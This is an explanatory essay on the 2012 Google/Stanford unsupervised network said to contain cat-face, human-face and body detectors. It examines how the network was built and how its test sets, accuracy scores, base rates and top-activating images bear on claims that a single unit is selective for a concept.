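# Cat-face and human-body detectors in unsupervised networks, and how to test claims that a unit is selective for a concept

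## The 2012 report and the terms needed to judge it

An artificial neural network passes an input, such as a photograph, through many layers of simple arithmetic. A unit is one scalar output inside the network, such as a neuron or one channel of a layer, and its activation is the number it outputs for a given image. To find out what a network has learned, researchers often look for images that raise a single unit's activation. If most of those images show a cat, they will naturally call the unit a cat detector. Whether the evidence justifies the name depends on what "detector" means and which other images the researchers tested.

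In a well-known 2012 paper, *Building High-level Features Using Large Scale Unsupervised Learning*, Le, Ranzato and colleagues at Google and Stanford University trained a very large network on still frames from YouTube. The network was unsupervised, meaning that it learned without human category labels. The team reported single units that acted as detectors for human faces, cat faces and human bodies.

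### What the team set out to test

At the time, building a face detector normally meant collecting many images that people had labelled as containing a face, often with a box drawn around it. Le and colleagues asked whether a class-specific detector, one tuned to a single kind of object, could be learned from unlabelled images alone. Earlier unsupervised methods had mostly produced detectors for edges and blobs. One earlier network had learned to detect faces, but its training images were aligned pictures from a single category, so a person had in effect already sorted them. The team suspected that high-level features were missing partly because researchers had shrunk their datasets and models to finish training in a practical time.

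A positive answer would be useful because labels are expensive. It would also bear on learning in general, because if a network can learn to group faces merely from seeing many of them, perhaps a baby can too, without supervision or reward.

The team's answer was yes. For each concept, they found the best unit and classified test images by whether its activation passed a threshold. This was 81.7% accurate for faces, 76.7% for bodies and 74.8% for cat faces, while always answering "no" would score 64.8%. The team tested for cats and bodies as a follow-up to the face result. In another version of the paper, Le and colleagues explain that they suspected the network had also learned body parts and pets because these were the most common objects in the YouTube frames.

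The team used labels only after training, to find the cat-face unit. They ran labelled test images through the finished network and picked the unit that best separated cat faces from other images. The phrase "without labels" therefore refers only to how the unit formed.

### The network, step by step

The training set held 10 million colour frames of 200 by 200 pixels, each taken from a different video to avoid near-duplicates. To estimate how common faces were, the team ran an off-the-shelf face detector on 100,000 small patches sampled at random from the frames and found faces in fewer than 3% of them. The share of whole frames containing a face could be much higher, since each patch covers only part of a frame. Le and colleagues give no such count for cats.

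The network consists of three stages with the same design, and the output of each stage is the input to the next. Within a stage, three operations follow one another:

1. Local filtering. Each filter unit sees an 18-by-18 patch of its input, across all channels (red, green and blue in the first stage), and outputs a weighted sum of the values there. Le (2012), in the conference slides of the same title, gives eight maps per stage, that is, eight parallel sheets of such units.
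2. L2 pooling. Each pooling unit takes a 5-by-5 neighbourhood of filter outputs from one map and outputs the square root of the sum of their squares.
3. Local contrast normalisation. From each pooled value the network subtracts a weighted average of the neighbouring values, then divides by a weighted measure of how large the neighbouring values are after that subtraction. A floor of 0.01 on the divisor prevents division by something close to zero. What is left is how far a response stands out from its surroundings, with overall contrast largely taken out.

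Three stages of three operations make the "nine layers" in the paper's description.

Pooling makes a network more tolerant to change. *Tera-scale deep learning* (Le, 2012) illustrates this with two filters that respond to the same edge at neighbouring locations. When the edge is at the first location, the filters output 1 and 0, and the pooled value is √(1² + 0²) = 1. When the edge moves to the second location, the filters output 0 and 1, and the pooled value is still 1. The pooling unit therefore detects the edge but discards its exact location.

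Unlike most image networks, the network built by Le and colleagues has separate filter weights for each position in the image. A convolutional network applies the same weights at every position, which builds in tolerance to shifts. With separate weights, neighbouring filters in a pool can differ in more than location, so the pool can learn to tolerate other changes, such as rotation or a change of size. The cat-face unit also receives input from only one region of the frame, and the design does not guarantee a matching unit for the neighbouring region.

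Leaving weights unshared increases the number of parameters to train. The network had about 1 billion, while other large networks of the day had around 10 million. Training ran on 1,000 machines with 16,000 processor cores for three days according to the paper, or for a week according to the conference slides.

### The training objective

Training adjusted the weights of each stage to make the following sum as small as possible:

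$$\text{cost}=\sum_{i=1}^{m}\Big(\lVert W_2 f_i-x_i\rVert^2+\lambda\,(p_{i1}+\dots+p_{ik})\Big)$$

$$\text{with}\quad f_i=W_1^{T}x_i\quad\text{and}\quad p_{ij}=\sqrt{\epsilon+H_j f_i^2}$$

$x_i$ is the input to the stage for training example $i$, and $m$ is the number of examples. The matrix $W_1$ holds the filter weights, $f_i$ is the list of filter outputs, and $p_{ij}$ is the response of pooling unit $j$, computed from the squares of those outputs. $W_2$ holds the weights used to reconstruct the input from the filter outputs. $H_j$ marks which filters belong to pooling unit $j$, and $k$ is the number of pooling units. The team fixed the weights in $H_j$ before training. The small constant $\epsilon$ keeps the square root smooth near zero, and $\lambda$, which the team set to 0.1, weights the second term relative to the first. The team trained all three stages together on the sum of their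 objectives.

The first term, reconstruction error, is the squared difference between the rebuilt input and the real one. It forces the filter outputs to keep information about the image. Without it, training could minimise the second term by setting every filter to zero. Le, Karpenko and colleagues had introduced this form of the objective a year earlier in *ICA with Reconstruction Cost for Efficient Overcomplete Feature Learning*, where they describe a subtler failure that it also prevents. Older versions of the method kept filters distinct by requiring them to be orthogonal (at right angles to one another, as vectors). In networks with local patches, this was practical only for filters at the same location, so filters at neighbouring locations often became copies of each other. A copy adds nothing to the reconstruction, so a reconstruction cost over the whole image pushes the filters to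 differ.

The second term is a sparsity penalty on the pooled responses. Apart from $\epsilon$, it is the sum of the pooling units' outputs, so it is lower when a few pools respond strongly than when many respond weakly. Suppose the squared filter outputs for some image total 4. The penalty (before multiplying by $\lambda$) is √4 = 2 if they all fall within one pool, and 1 + 1 + 1 + 1 = 4 if they are spread evenly over four. The penalty is therefore lower when filters that tend to respond to the same images share a pool, and training pushes the filters in each pool toward responding together.

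Nothing in this formula refers to cats or other objects, but there is a plausible explanation of how it could produce a cat-face unit. The sum runs over millions of frames, so a pattern that recurs in many of them contributes a lot to the total, and a filter that captures the pattern lowers the total substantially. The third stage takes its inputs from earlier stages, whose outputs may already represent corners, curves and patches of texture. Cat faces have two eyes, a nose and two pointed ears in roughly the same arrangement. One third-stage filter fitted to that arrangement could cover it with a single active pool, whereas separate filters for the parts would activate several. Pooling would then merge variants in which the face is slightly shifted, larger or turned.

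This is an argument that such a unit could arise, but it falls well short of a derivation. One experiment supports the role of frequency. When the team removed every frame in which the face detector found a face and retrained the network, the best unit's accuracy on faces dropped from 81.7% to 72.5%. They report no matching experiment for cats or bodies. The argument also has a gap, because training favours frequent patterns, and a frequent pattern need not match the concept. A pale rounded shape with two dark spots in its upper half appears in cat faces, but also in many dogs, owls and stuffed toys. A filter for that shape could lower the objective as much as a filter for cats, or more, since the shape is more common.

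### Grandmother cells

Le and colleagues took inspiration from the conjecture in neuroscience that "grandmother cells" exist. *Genealogy of the "Grandmother Cell"* (Gross, 2002) defines a grandmother cell as a neuron that would respond only to one specific, complex and meaningful stimulus, such as one's grandmother. The name comes from a tall tale that Jerry Lettvin told in a course at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology around 1969. In it, a neurosurgeon removes some 18,000 cells that respond only to a patient's mother, however she is shown, which leaves the patient unable to remember her. The surgeon then turns to grandmother cells. The Polish neurophysiologist Jerzy Konorski had seriously proposed much the same idea in 1967, calling the cells "gnostic" neurons. The rival view, ensemble coding, is that the brain represents a grandmother by a pattern of activity across many cells,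 none of them dedicated to her. Each cell responds somewhat differently to wrinkles, white hair or old women in general. Gross, whose laboratory discovered face-selective neurons in monkeys, notes that most of these neurons don't meet the strict definition of a grandmother cell, because even the most selective usually respond, if more weakly, to a variety of faces. The 2012 units are more like these face neurons than Lettvin's cells, since the team looked for a response to cat faces in general rather than to one particular cat.

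### Hits, false alarms and base rates

Using a unit as a cat detector requires a threshold to turn its numerical output into a yes or no. Activations above the threshold count as "cat", and those below it count as "no cat". Comparing these answers with the correct labels gives four counts. The figures below are from an invented test of 1,000 images.

| | Shows a cat face | Shows no cat face | Total |
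|---|---|---|---|
| Above threshold | 80 | 90 | 170 |
| Below threshold | 20 | 810 | 830 |
| Total | 100 | 900 | 1,000 |

The hit rate, or recall, is the share of cat images that lie above the threshold, here 80 of 100, or 80%. The false-alarm rate is the share of images without a cat that lie above it, here 90 of 900, or 10%. Precision is the share of images above the threshold that show a cat, here 80 of 170, or 47%. The base rate is the share of cat images in the whole set, here 10%. Raising the threshold never increases the hit rate or the false-alarm rate, so either one alone means little. For example, a threshold low enough to let every image through gives a hit rate of 100%.

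Precision behaves differently from the other two rates because it depends on how many cats the experimenter put into the test. Powers (2020), in *Evaluation*, writes it as

$$\text{precision}=\frac{\text{hit rate}}{\text{hit rate}+c\times\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

where $c$ is the number of images without the concept for each image with it. In the table $c$ is 9. Keep the same unit and the same threshold, and change only the mix of images. At a base rate of 35%, about that of the 2012 cat test, precision rises to 81%. At a base rate of 1% it falls to about 7%, and nearly all of the "cats" are something else.

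Accuracy, the share of all answers that are right, has the same weakness. The unit in the table classifies 890 of 1,000 images correctly, or 89%, while answering "no cat" every time would get 90%.

Papers differ in which quantity they call recall and which they call precision, so readers comparing them need to check the definitions. *Error-margin Analysis for Hidden Neuron Activation Labels* (2024) uses the terms as above. Oikarinen, Yan and Weng (2025), in *Evaluating Neuron Explanations*, swap them. They test how well a verbal label for a unit predicts when the unit will be active, so they treat the unit's activity as the truth and the label as the prediction. Their example has six pictures (two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo) and a unit that is active on the dogs and the cat. For the label "dog" they report a recall of 0.67 and a precision of 1. In the usual terms the same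 unit, taken as a dog detector, has a recall of 1, because it catches both dogs, and a precision of 0.67, because one of its three active pictures is a cat.

### Four claims behind the word "detector"

Dean and Ng (2012) wrote in Google's public announcement, *Using large-scale brain simulations for machine learning and A.I.*, that one neuron had learned to "respond strongly" to pictures of cats. Their picture caption says the neuron "learned to detect cats", and a few lines later they credit the network with having discovered what a cat looks like. The paper itself calls the face unit "highly selective" and concludes that the network learned the concepts of cat faces and human bodies. These similar-sounding phrases make different claims, and each needs its own kind of evidence.

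The weakest claim is that the unit responds more to cats on average. This can be true even if the unit is a poor guide to whether a given picture shows a cat. Suppose its activation is 0 for nine out of ten cat pictures, 10 for the tenth, and 0.5 for every picture without a cat. The average for cat pictures is 1, twice the average for the others, yet nine out of ten cat pictures score lower than every picture without a cat.

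A claim that the unit *classifies* cats well needs a single threshold with a high hit rate and a low false-alarm rate. The rates required depend on the purpose. A unit that misses half of all cats might be good enough for collecting cat pictures but not for counting cats. The claim also depends on the distractors, the images without a cat that served as negatives. A low false-alarm rate on random photographs doesn't show how the unit would respond to foxes. Gale, Martin and colleagues (2020), in *Are there any 'object detectors' in the hidden layers of CNNs*, compared several selectivity measures on the same units of an image classifier. The units that scored as most selective had poor hit rates, high false-alarm rates or both, so units in real networks can look selective and still classify poorly.

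Another claim is that the unit responds only to cats. Gale and colleagues define a strict version, called localist selectivity, in which every image of the class produces a higher activation than every image outside it. Some threshold would then give a hit rate of 100% and a false-alarm rate of zero. The 2012 cat-face unit falls far short of this standard, since even its best threshold misclassified about a quarter of the test images. Even a perfect result would not prove the claim, because a single untested image of something else, such as an owl, could still activate the unit more than some image of a cat does.

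The remaining claim is that the network uses the unit to represent cats. Lettvin's surgeon tested this kind of claim by removing the cells. Activations alone cannot settle it, because later parts of a network may not use a unit even if it tracks cats perfectly. A network may also represent cats well through a pattern across hundreds of units, none of which would be a decent detector by itself. For the 2012 network, it is unclear what "use" would mean. The paper's description of the top neurons suggests that the cat-face unit is at the output of the third stage. If so, nothing in the YouTube-trained network takes its activation as input, because the reconstruction is computed from the filter outputs, two steps earlier.

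## What the 2012 classification test measured

The accuracy figures in the 2012 paper measure how well individual units classify images. Le and colleagues tested each concept on a separate set of labelled images. The 74.8% figure for cat faces, for example, is one unit's accuracy on the cat-face set, and what it means depends on which images were in that set.

### The three test sets

The face test used 37,000 images. Of these, 13,026 were faces from Labeled Faces in the Wild, a public collection of photographs of 5,749 named people. Its compilers had run an automatic face detector on many pictures, removed the false detections by hand, and cropped each remaining picture to centre the face. The other 23,974 images were distractors drawn at random from ImageNet, a collection of about 14 million web photographs sorted under nearly 22,000 nouns.

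The positives in the cat test were 10,000 pictures that Zhang, Sun and Tang (2008) had collected for *Cat Head Detection* to build a detector from labelled examples. Most came from Flickr, and most show the cat nearly face-on. The 18,409 distractors were again random images from ImageNet. The 2012 team chose that number to keep the share of positives at about 35%, as in the face test.

The body test had the same number of positives (13,026) and negatives (23,974) as the face test, but both groups came from one dataset. *A New Benchmark for Stereo-Based Pedestrian Detection* (Keller, Enzweiler and Gavrila, 2011) describes this dataset, which Le and colleagues cite under the year 2009. It consists of black-and-white street scenes recorded in Aachen, Germany, by a pair of cameras mounted on a car. "Human body" in this test therefore means a pedestrian, usually upright and seen from a vehicle,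 against a background of road and buildings. The test doesn't include people sitting on a sofa or filmed from the chest up, whom one would expect to see often on YouTube.

The body set may also contain fewer people than its size suggests. Keller and colleagues made the 15,660 positive samples in the training part of the pedestrian dataset by shifting and mirroring pictures of only 3,915 pedestrians. Le and colleagues do not say which part of the dataset they used, but if they used the training part, each pedestrian appears in the test more than three times on average. The training part has only about 15,600 ready-made negatives, so some of the 23,974 negatives in the test must have come from elsewhere in the dataset.

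In the face and cat tests, a unit could gain accuracy by responding to differences between the photo collections, such as framing or image quality. This is less of a worry in the body test because its images came from a shared source. The faces in the face test were already centred, and the team resized the images to fit the part of the frame that feeds the top units, so the test doesn't measure whether the face unit would respond to a small face in the corner of a video frame.

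### How the team scored a unit

For each unit in the network, the team found the lowest and highest activation over the test images and placed 20 equally spaced thresholds between them. If a unit's activations ran from −10 to 11, for example, the thresholds would be −9, −8 and so on up to 10. The team computed the accuracy at each threshold and kept the best as the unit's score, then reported the unit with the highest score.

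The test used the same images to choose the unit, choose its threshold and calculate the published accuracy, which tends to make the accuracy too high. The coarse grid of thresholds can lower it slightly, because the best threshold may fall between two of the 20 tested. Le and colleagues call the face images a "hold-out test set". The images were held out from training the network's weights, which used only YouTube frames, but not from choosing the unit. For cats, Le and colleagues could have used separate images to choose the unit and to test it, because Zhang and colleagues had already divided their 10,000 pictures into 5,000 for training, 2,000 for validation and 3,000 for testing.

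The protocol also gives nearly every unit a minimum score. A threshold near the top of a unit's range usually classifies almost every image as negative, which is 64.8% accurate in all three tests. The paper labels this figure "random guess", although tossing a coin would score 50%. It is best to judge each method by how far it rises above 64.8%.

### The scores and their rivals

The table gives the accuracy of the best unit, template or other feature that each method produced, in per cent.

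| Method | Faces | Cat faces | Bodies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always answering "no" | 64.8 | 64.8 | 64.8 |
| Same network with random weights | 67.0 | 66.0 | 66.5 |
| Best of 100,000 templates | 74.0 | 67.8 | 68.1 |
| Best first-layer unit | 71.0 | 67.1 | 67.2 |
| Autoencoder, three layers | 72.3 | 67.5 | 71.2 |
| Autoencoder, six layers | 70.9 | 68.3 | 69.8 |
| K-means | 72.5 | 68.5 | 69.3 |
| Network trained without contrast normalisation | 78.5 | 69.3 | 71.8 |
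| Full trained network | 81.7 | 74.8 | 76.7 |

A few of these numbers vary within Le and colleagues' paper, but not by enough to change any comparison. The cat-face unit scores 74.8% in the text and 74.6% in one part of the results table, and the body unit scores 76.7% and 76.8%. The best cat template scores 67.2% in the text and 67.8% in the table.

The random-weight network has the same design as the full one but no training. The templates are an even simpler baseline. The team cut 100,000 patches, each the size of a test image, at random from the training frames. They treated each picture as a long list of numbers and compared every patch with every test image by the cosine of the angle between them. Two pictures with the same pattern of light and dark get a value near 1 even if one has less contrast, but a template has no tolerance for a face that is larger or turned. The team then searched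 20 thresholds for each patch and kept the best patch.

An autoencoder is a network trained to reconstruct its own input. K-means sorts images into clusters and represents each cluster by its average, or centroid. For K-means, the team used 30,000 centroids and shrank the images to 40 by 40 pixels to save computation. They tuned both methods for the best performance their computing resources allowed and ran them, like the main network, on 1,000 machines for three days. This makes the comparison fairly serious, although shrinking the images may have removed detail that K-means could have used.

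All three units were more accurate than every alternative in the table, by margins that chance in drawing the test images is unlikely to explain. With 28,409 images, the standard error of the cat unit's accuracy is about a quarter of a percentage point, and the unit scored 6.3 points higher than K-means, the best result from a different method. So training on YouTube frames produced something that the simpler methods lacked.

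The share of a unit's gain that a single template can match depends on the concept. The face unit rises 16.9 points above the zero point and the best template rises 9.2, more than half as much, probably because the faces are centred. For cats, the unit gains 10 points and the best template only 3. The cat unit is the weaker classifier, but a template accounts for less of its performance, which is consistent with the remark by Zhang and colleagues that cat heads vary much more than human faces do. Leaving out contrast normalisation lowered the cat and body units' scores by about 5 points each, against 3.2 for the face unit.

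### From accuracy to hit rates

Le and colleagues published histograms of the units' activations but neither hit rates nor false-alarm rates. The accuracies nevertheless limit what those rates could have been. Let $A$ be the accuracy, $p$ the base rate, $h$ the hit rate and $f$ the false-alarm rate. Correct answers consist of the positives above the threshold and the negatives below it, so

$$A=p\,h+(1-p)(1-f)$$

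and, solving for the hit rate,

$$h=\frac{A-(1-p)}{p}+\frac{1-p}{p}\,f$$

In the cat test, $p$ is 0.352 and $A$ is 0.748, which gives $h = 0.284 + 1.84f$. A unit with no false alarms would reach the published accuracy by detecting only 28% of the cats. Each additional percentage point in the false-alarm rate raises the required hit rate by 1.84 points, because the test has 1.84 distractors for each cat. The same calculation gives the following hit rates for the other two concepts.

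| False-alarm rate | Faces (81.7%) | Cat faces (74.8%) | Bodies (76.7%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 48% | 28% | 34% |
| 10% | 66% | 47% | 52% |
| 20% | 85% | 65% | 71% |

The range ends where the hit rate reaches 100%, at a false-alarm rate of 39% for cats, 36% for bodies and 28% for faces.

The cat unit classified about 21,250 of the 28,409 images correctly, about 2,840 more than the 18,409 that always answering "no" would get right. It could have reached the same accuracy by flagging 2,840 cats and nothing else, or by flagging 6,520 cats along with 3,680 pictures of other things. In the first case, the unit would respond rarely but be very reliable when it did. In the second, it would be a rather loose detector of something that cats often have.

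The detectors are easier to compare at a fixed false-alarm rate. At 10%, the cat-face unit's accuracy implies a hit rate of 47%, compared with 27% for the best cat template and 22% for the best unit in the untrained network. The cat-face unit does considerably better than the other two, but it would still miss more than half of the cats.

### When cats are rare

More than a third of the images in the cat test show cats, far more than in most image collections. Suppose instead that cat faces appear in 1 image in 1,000, and that the unit's hit rate and false-alarm rate stay the same. A million images would then contain 1,000 cat faces. At a threshold that gives a 10% false-alarm rate, the unit would flag 468 of them and 99,900 other images. Its precision would be just under 0.5%, compared with 72% in the 2012 test at the same threshold.

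With a false-alarm rate of 20%, precision falls to 0.3%, and even with a rate of 1% it is only about 3%. With no false alarms, the unit would flag 284 cats and nothing else, and precision would be 100%. All four cases are consistent with an accuracy of 74.8%. Anyone using the unit to search for cats would need to know which case holds, and would probably set a higher threshold than the one that maximised accuracy in the test. The number of cats that would remain above that higher threshold is unknown.

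Pedestrian detection has the same problem. Keller and colleagues caution that results on cropped images may not carry over to a complete system, because a detector may scan thousands of regions in a street scene that contains few pedestrians. Their single-camera setup generated 5,920 candidate regions per image. If the 2012 body unit had a false-alarm rate of 10% on such regions, it would raise nearly 600 false alarms in each image without a pedestrian.

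### Cats and people among the distractors

Le and colleagues say only that they drew the ImageNet distractors at random. They mention no check for faces among the distractors in the face test or for cats in the cat test, and a picture's ImageNet label doesn't rule out either. Yang, Qinami and colleagues (2019) explain in *Towards Fairer Datasets* that ImageNet's builders searched the web for pictures of each noun and had paid workers select those that showed the named thing, whatever else was in view. A photograph under "barber chair" may well include a barber. The full collection also has 2,832 categories of people, which account for about 8.3% of its images.

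The best published count of faces covers a widely used subset of ImageNet with 1,000 categories, only three of which are of people. In *A Study of Face Obfuscation in ImageNet*, Yang, Yau and colleagues (2021) ran a commercial face detector over the subset and had workers correct the results. They found at least one face in 243,198 of 1,431,093 images, or 17%. The share was 59% for clothing and 48% for musical instruments, but under 2% for birds and insects.

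*Automating Ambiguity* (2022) gives a much lower figure for the same subset, based on an automatic face model without human correction. The model found 101,070 people in 83,436 images. The reported prevalence of 7.6% is the number of people divided by the total number of images; the share of images with a person is closer to 6%. The human-corrected count deserves more weight because the workers could add faces that the software had missed. Both counts leave out the full collection's many categories of people, so faces might well be more common in a random draw from all of ImageNet than in either count.

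If 17% of the distractors in the face test showed a face, about 4,080 images with faces were labeled "no face". A perfect face detector would have responded to all of them, and each response would have counted as an error, so its accuracy would have been 89%. If only 6% showed a face, the maximum would be about 96%. The face unit may therefore be somewhat better at detecting faces than its measured accuracy of 81.7%. The correction is uncertain, though, because many faces in ImageNet are small or in the background, and a unit tuned to a large central face might correctly not respond to them.

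Cats among the distractor images are a much smaller problem. In a talk that Digitalcast transcribed, Fei-Fei Li, who led the ImageNet project, said that the collection had more than 62,000 cats, domestic and wild, among 15 million images. At that rate, a random draw of 18,409 distractors would include about 76 cats, too few to change the accuracy by more than 0.3 points. But with so few cats, the test could barely measure whether the unit distinguished house cats from other members of the cat family, which Zhang and colleagues note share a similar face geometry and head shape. Even fewer distractors would have shown a lion or a lynx, so a unit that could not tell these from house cats would have lost almost no accuracy.

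Keller and colleagues cropped the negatives in the pedestrian dataset from scenes without pedestrians, so the negatives should contain few or no people. But random pieces of street are mostly easy to reject. When Keller and colleagues retrained their single-camera detector on background regions that it had misclassified as people, its false alarms fell by a factor of 14 at a detection rate of about 60%. The random crops evidently left out many of the shapes most easily confused with a pedestrian.

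### Controls that only the face unit received

The team examined the face unit more closely than the other two. In the most informative control, they retrained the network without face frames, and the best unit then reached 72.5% accuracy on faces, less than the best template. They had picked out those frames with a detector from the software library OpenCV, whose face detector had also found the faces in Labeled Faces in the Wild, so the removal took out roughly the kind of face that the test contained.

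The drop of 9.2 points is good evidence that the face unit depended on frames with faces in them, but weaker evidence that the faces themselves were responsible. Frames with faces also tend to show shoulders, clothes and living rooms, and removing them made the training set smaller. Removing the same number of frames at random would have shown how much the smaller size mattered, but Le and colleagues report no such run. Accuracy fell to 72.5%, which is still above 64.8%. At a false-alarm rate of 10%, that score implies a hit rate of 40%. The retrained network may have learned from faces that the detector missed, or it may have had a unit for some simpler pattern, such as a pale oval in the middle of the picture.

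A second group of controls measured how the face unit's activation changed as a face changed. The team took 10 face images, enlarged, shrank and shifted them, and plotted the unit's average activation. For rotation they used 10 sequences from another face collection, each showing one person turning away from the camera. According to the conference slides by Le and colleagues, the plots cover sizes from 0.4 to 1.6 times the original, rotations up to 90 degrees (a full profile) and shifts of up to 20 pixels. The team concluded that the unit was robust to all these changes.

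This is useful evidence that the unit doesn't just match a fixed template, but 10 faces are few, and an average can stay high even when the activation for some faces falls sharply. The curves also don't measure selectivity. A unit that responded to any pale oval would tolerate changes of size and position just as well. To show that the face unit remained a good detector, the team would have had to transform the distractors too and check that the faces still scored higher.

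Le and colleagues also retrained the network with different filter sizes and numbers of maps, and its accuracy on human faces changed only slightly. They report none of these controls for cat faces or human bodies. In the paper's conclusion, they nevertheless describe the units for all three concepts as tolerant of rotation and changes in size.

The paper also reports no cross-tests, which would run a unit for one concept on the positive images for another. The obvious ones would show human faces to the cat-face unit and portraits to the body unit. Confusion between human and animal faces is plausible. The commercial face detector in the ImageNet count was built specifically to find human faces, yet it produced 32 false detections on 50 pictures of gorillas and 20 on 50 pictures of Bernese mountain dogs before workers corrected them.

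A unit that responds to both cat faces and human faces could have produced the published cat accuracy of 74.8%. Suppose that 17% of the distractors in the cat test included a human face, and that the unit passed its threshold on all of those and on no other distractor. It would then need to pass its threshold on only 60% of the cats to score 74.8%. The team already had 13,026 photographs of human faces to test this with.

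## What pictures of a unit's favourite images can show

An accuracy score measures how often a unit is right, but it doesn't show what the images that activate the unit look like. Le and colleagues therefore published two kinds of picture, which did more than the scores to make the units famous. One kind is a page of top-activating images, the test images that produced a unit's highest activations. The other is a synthesised image, whose pixels an optimisation program adjusts to activate the unit as strongly as possible. The team used both to check whether the face unit's ideal input is a face, and concluded that it is.

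### How the team made the pictures

Finding the top-activating images is simple. The team ran the test images through the network, sorted them by the unit's activation and printed the top of the list. For the synthesised image, they solved an optimisation problem:

$$x^*=\arg\max_x f(x;W,H)\quad\text{subject to}\quad\lVert x\rVert_2=1$$

Here $x$ is the image as a list of pixel values, $f$ is the unit's activation, and $W$ and $H$ are the weights of the trained network, which stay fixed. The paper prints "arg min", but its text describes maximising the activation. The constraint holds the length of $x$, the square root of the sum of its squared values, at 1. Without such a limit, a search can often raise the activation just by increasing the contrast.

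The search is a form of gradient ascent. At each step, the program computes how a small change to each pixel would affect the activation, adjusts all the pixels slightly in the direction that raises the activation fastest, and rescales the image to length 1.

A template outputs a weighted sum $w\cdot x$, so no search is needed to find the image of length 1 that maximises its output. That image is $w/\lVert w\rVert$, the template itself, and it shows everything about the unit except its scale. The cat-face unit's activation, by contrast, depends on three stages of filtering, pooling and normalisation. Its synthesised image is one peak of a complicated function, which may have other peaks that look nothing like a cat.

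Le and colleagues acknowledge that a numerical search can get stuck at a local optimum, and that top-activating images may reflect noise. They regard the two methods as complementary, which is reasonable, since an accident in one is unlikely to recur in the other. But the methods don't always agree. *Deep Dreams Are Made of This* (2026) describes a feature for human figures in a multi-step image generator. The feature's activity peaked three times over the steps. Synthesis produced human figures at two of the peaks, in line with the dataset examples, but only plain images at the other. Even if the methods agreed perfectly, much of the unit's behaviour would remain unexamined, because both test only the upper end of its range.

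### What 48 images leave out

The face figure shows 48 test images, about 0.4% of the 13,026 faces in the test and about 0.1% of the whole set. Even if all 48 are faces, a unit that responded to those 48 and none of the other 12,978 would produce the same figure. This is an extreme case, but some of the units that Gale and colleagues scored as highly selective had poor hit rates.

A page of top images can also hide false alarms. The cat-face unit's accuracy implies that, at a threshold with a 10% false-alarm rate, it would flag about 4,680 cats and 1,840 other images. The top 48 would be less than 1% of these and might well include no false alarms.

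The composition of the test set matters too. Faces made up 35% of the face test, so 48 images drawn at random would include about 17 faces. Luck can't plausibly explain a page of 48 faces, but a high base rate makes a unit look more selective on such a page, just as it raises precision. Suppose a cat picture is 20 times as likely as any other picture to activate a unit in the top part of its range. If 35% of the images show cats, about 44 of 48 images from that part of the range will be cats. If 1% do, only about 8 will be, and the page will look like a jumble.

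The test set also determines what kinds of cat or body can appear. In the appendix to the 2012 paper, Le and colleagues point out that the body unit's top images are black and white because the test images are. The network had trained on colour frames, so the figure is not evidence that the unit prefers black-and-white pictures. Other effects of the test set are easier to miss. The body test consists of street scenes, for example, so the top images could not include a floor lamp even if one activated the unit more than any pedestrian did.

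### One neuron, several apparent meanings

Bolukbasi, Pearce and colleagues showed how badly this can mislead in *An Interpretability Illusion for BERT* (2021). BERT is a language model that can represent a sentence as a list of 768 numbers, each the output of one neuron. They ran 624,712 sentences through it from four datasets: questions from Quora, two collections of Wikipedia text, and novels. For a given neuron, they then read the ten sentences from each dataset that activated it most.

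For neuron 221, the top Quora sentences were questions about the meaning of songs. In one of the Wikipedia collections, the top sentences described historical events and began with a date. In the novels, they described people taking out objects such as a business card or a walkie-talkie. Anyone who looked at only one dataset would have formed a clear and confident interpretation that the next dataset contradicted.

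To find out how common this was, pairs of annotators looked for patterns in sets of ten sentences, without knowing whether the sentences were top-activating or randomly chosen. Both annotators found a pattern in 80% of the top-activating sets for neurons and 82% of those for random directions in the network's output space, but in only 14% of the sets of randomly chosen sentences. So the top-activating sentences did have something in common, but the patterns changed from dataset to dataset, with an average of 2.5 distinct patterns per neuron.

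Bolukbasi and colleagues trace the illusion to three causes:

- Each dataset covers only a narrow slice of language. A simple classifier could tell from BERT's output which of the four a sentence came from.
- BERT places similar sentences near one another, so the top ten may all come from one small neighbourhood. They will then share a theme whether or not the neuron tracks that theme elsewhere.
- People see patterns too readily, and some more than others. One annotator found a pattern in 56% of cases, while another averaged 1.6 patterns per case.

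Some meanings were consistent across datasets. The researchers checked whether common words became steadily more or less frequent as a neuron's activation rose. Within a single dataset, 23% to 30% of word-neuron pairs showed such a trend. Only 1.9% showed it in all four datasets, though this is still far more than chance would produce.

The researchers left images to future work, but all three causes could plausibly apply there. Grey street scenes and Flickr photographs of cats are at least as distinct as Quora questions and novels. The cat test also contained 10,000 pictures of much the same kind, a large neighbourhood from which a page of similar top images could easily come. However, Bolukbasi and colleagues picked neurons at random and then looked for a meaning, whereas Le and colleagues picked the unit with the best accuracy over the whole cat test. The cat interpretation therefore rests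 on much more than a page of examples, but it is uncertain whether it holds for images unlike those in the test. The 2012 figures use only the test sets, so an easy check would be to print the unit's top images from several sources, including the YouTube frames.

### Do the pictures help people predict a unit's response?

If a picture shows what a unit responds to, someone who has studied the picture should be able to predict the unit's response to a new image. *Exemplary Natural Images Explain CNN Activations Better than State-of-the-Art Feature Visualization* (Borowski, Zimmermann and colleagues, 2020) tested this on a network trained to classify labelled photographs. Participants studied images that activated a unit very strongly and others that activated it very weakly. They then saw two new photographs, one from each extreme, and chose the one they thought would activate the unit strongly.

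Participants were right 82% of the time with synthesised images and 92% with natural ones, compared with a chance level of 50%. The researchers had included the natural images only as a baseline. Experts did no better than lay people. In another condition, participants saw a single strongly activating image and no weakly activating ones, much like someone who has seen only the famous synthesised picture of the cat. Accuracy fell to 64% for synthesised images and 73% for natural ones.

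*How Well do Feature Visualizations Support Causal Understanding of CNN Activations?* (Zimmermann, Borowski and colleagues, 2021) found that pictures helped people slightly to predict what would activate a unit, and that synthesised pictures had no special advantage. The comparison matters because dog eyes usually come with dog faces, so natural examples may not reveal which of the two a unit needs, and synthesised pictures might isolate the cause better. Participants saw two versions of a photograph, each with a square patch covered in a different place, and chose which would activate the unit more. They were right 67% of the time with synthesised pictures, 66% to 67% with the alternatives, and 60% with no pictures.

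These tests used the images that activated a unit most and least, which makes the choice as easy as possible. Zimmermann, Klein and Brendel (2023), in *Scale Alone Does not Improve Mechanistic Interpretability in Vision Models*, made it slightly harder by taking the strongly activating photograph from the 99th percentile of the unit's activations rather than from the very top. Accuracy dropped sharply with natural examples and fell close to chance with synthesised ones. This matters for the cat-face unit because a detector has to work far below the top 1% of its range. At a 10% false-alarm rate, the unit would flag about 23% of its test images, and its mistakes would be in the region where the pictures are least informative.

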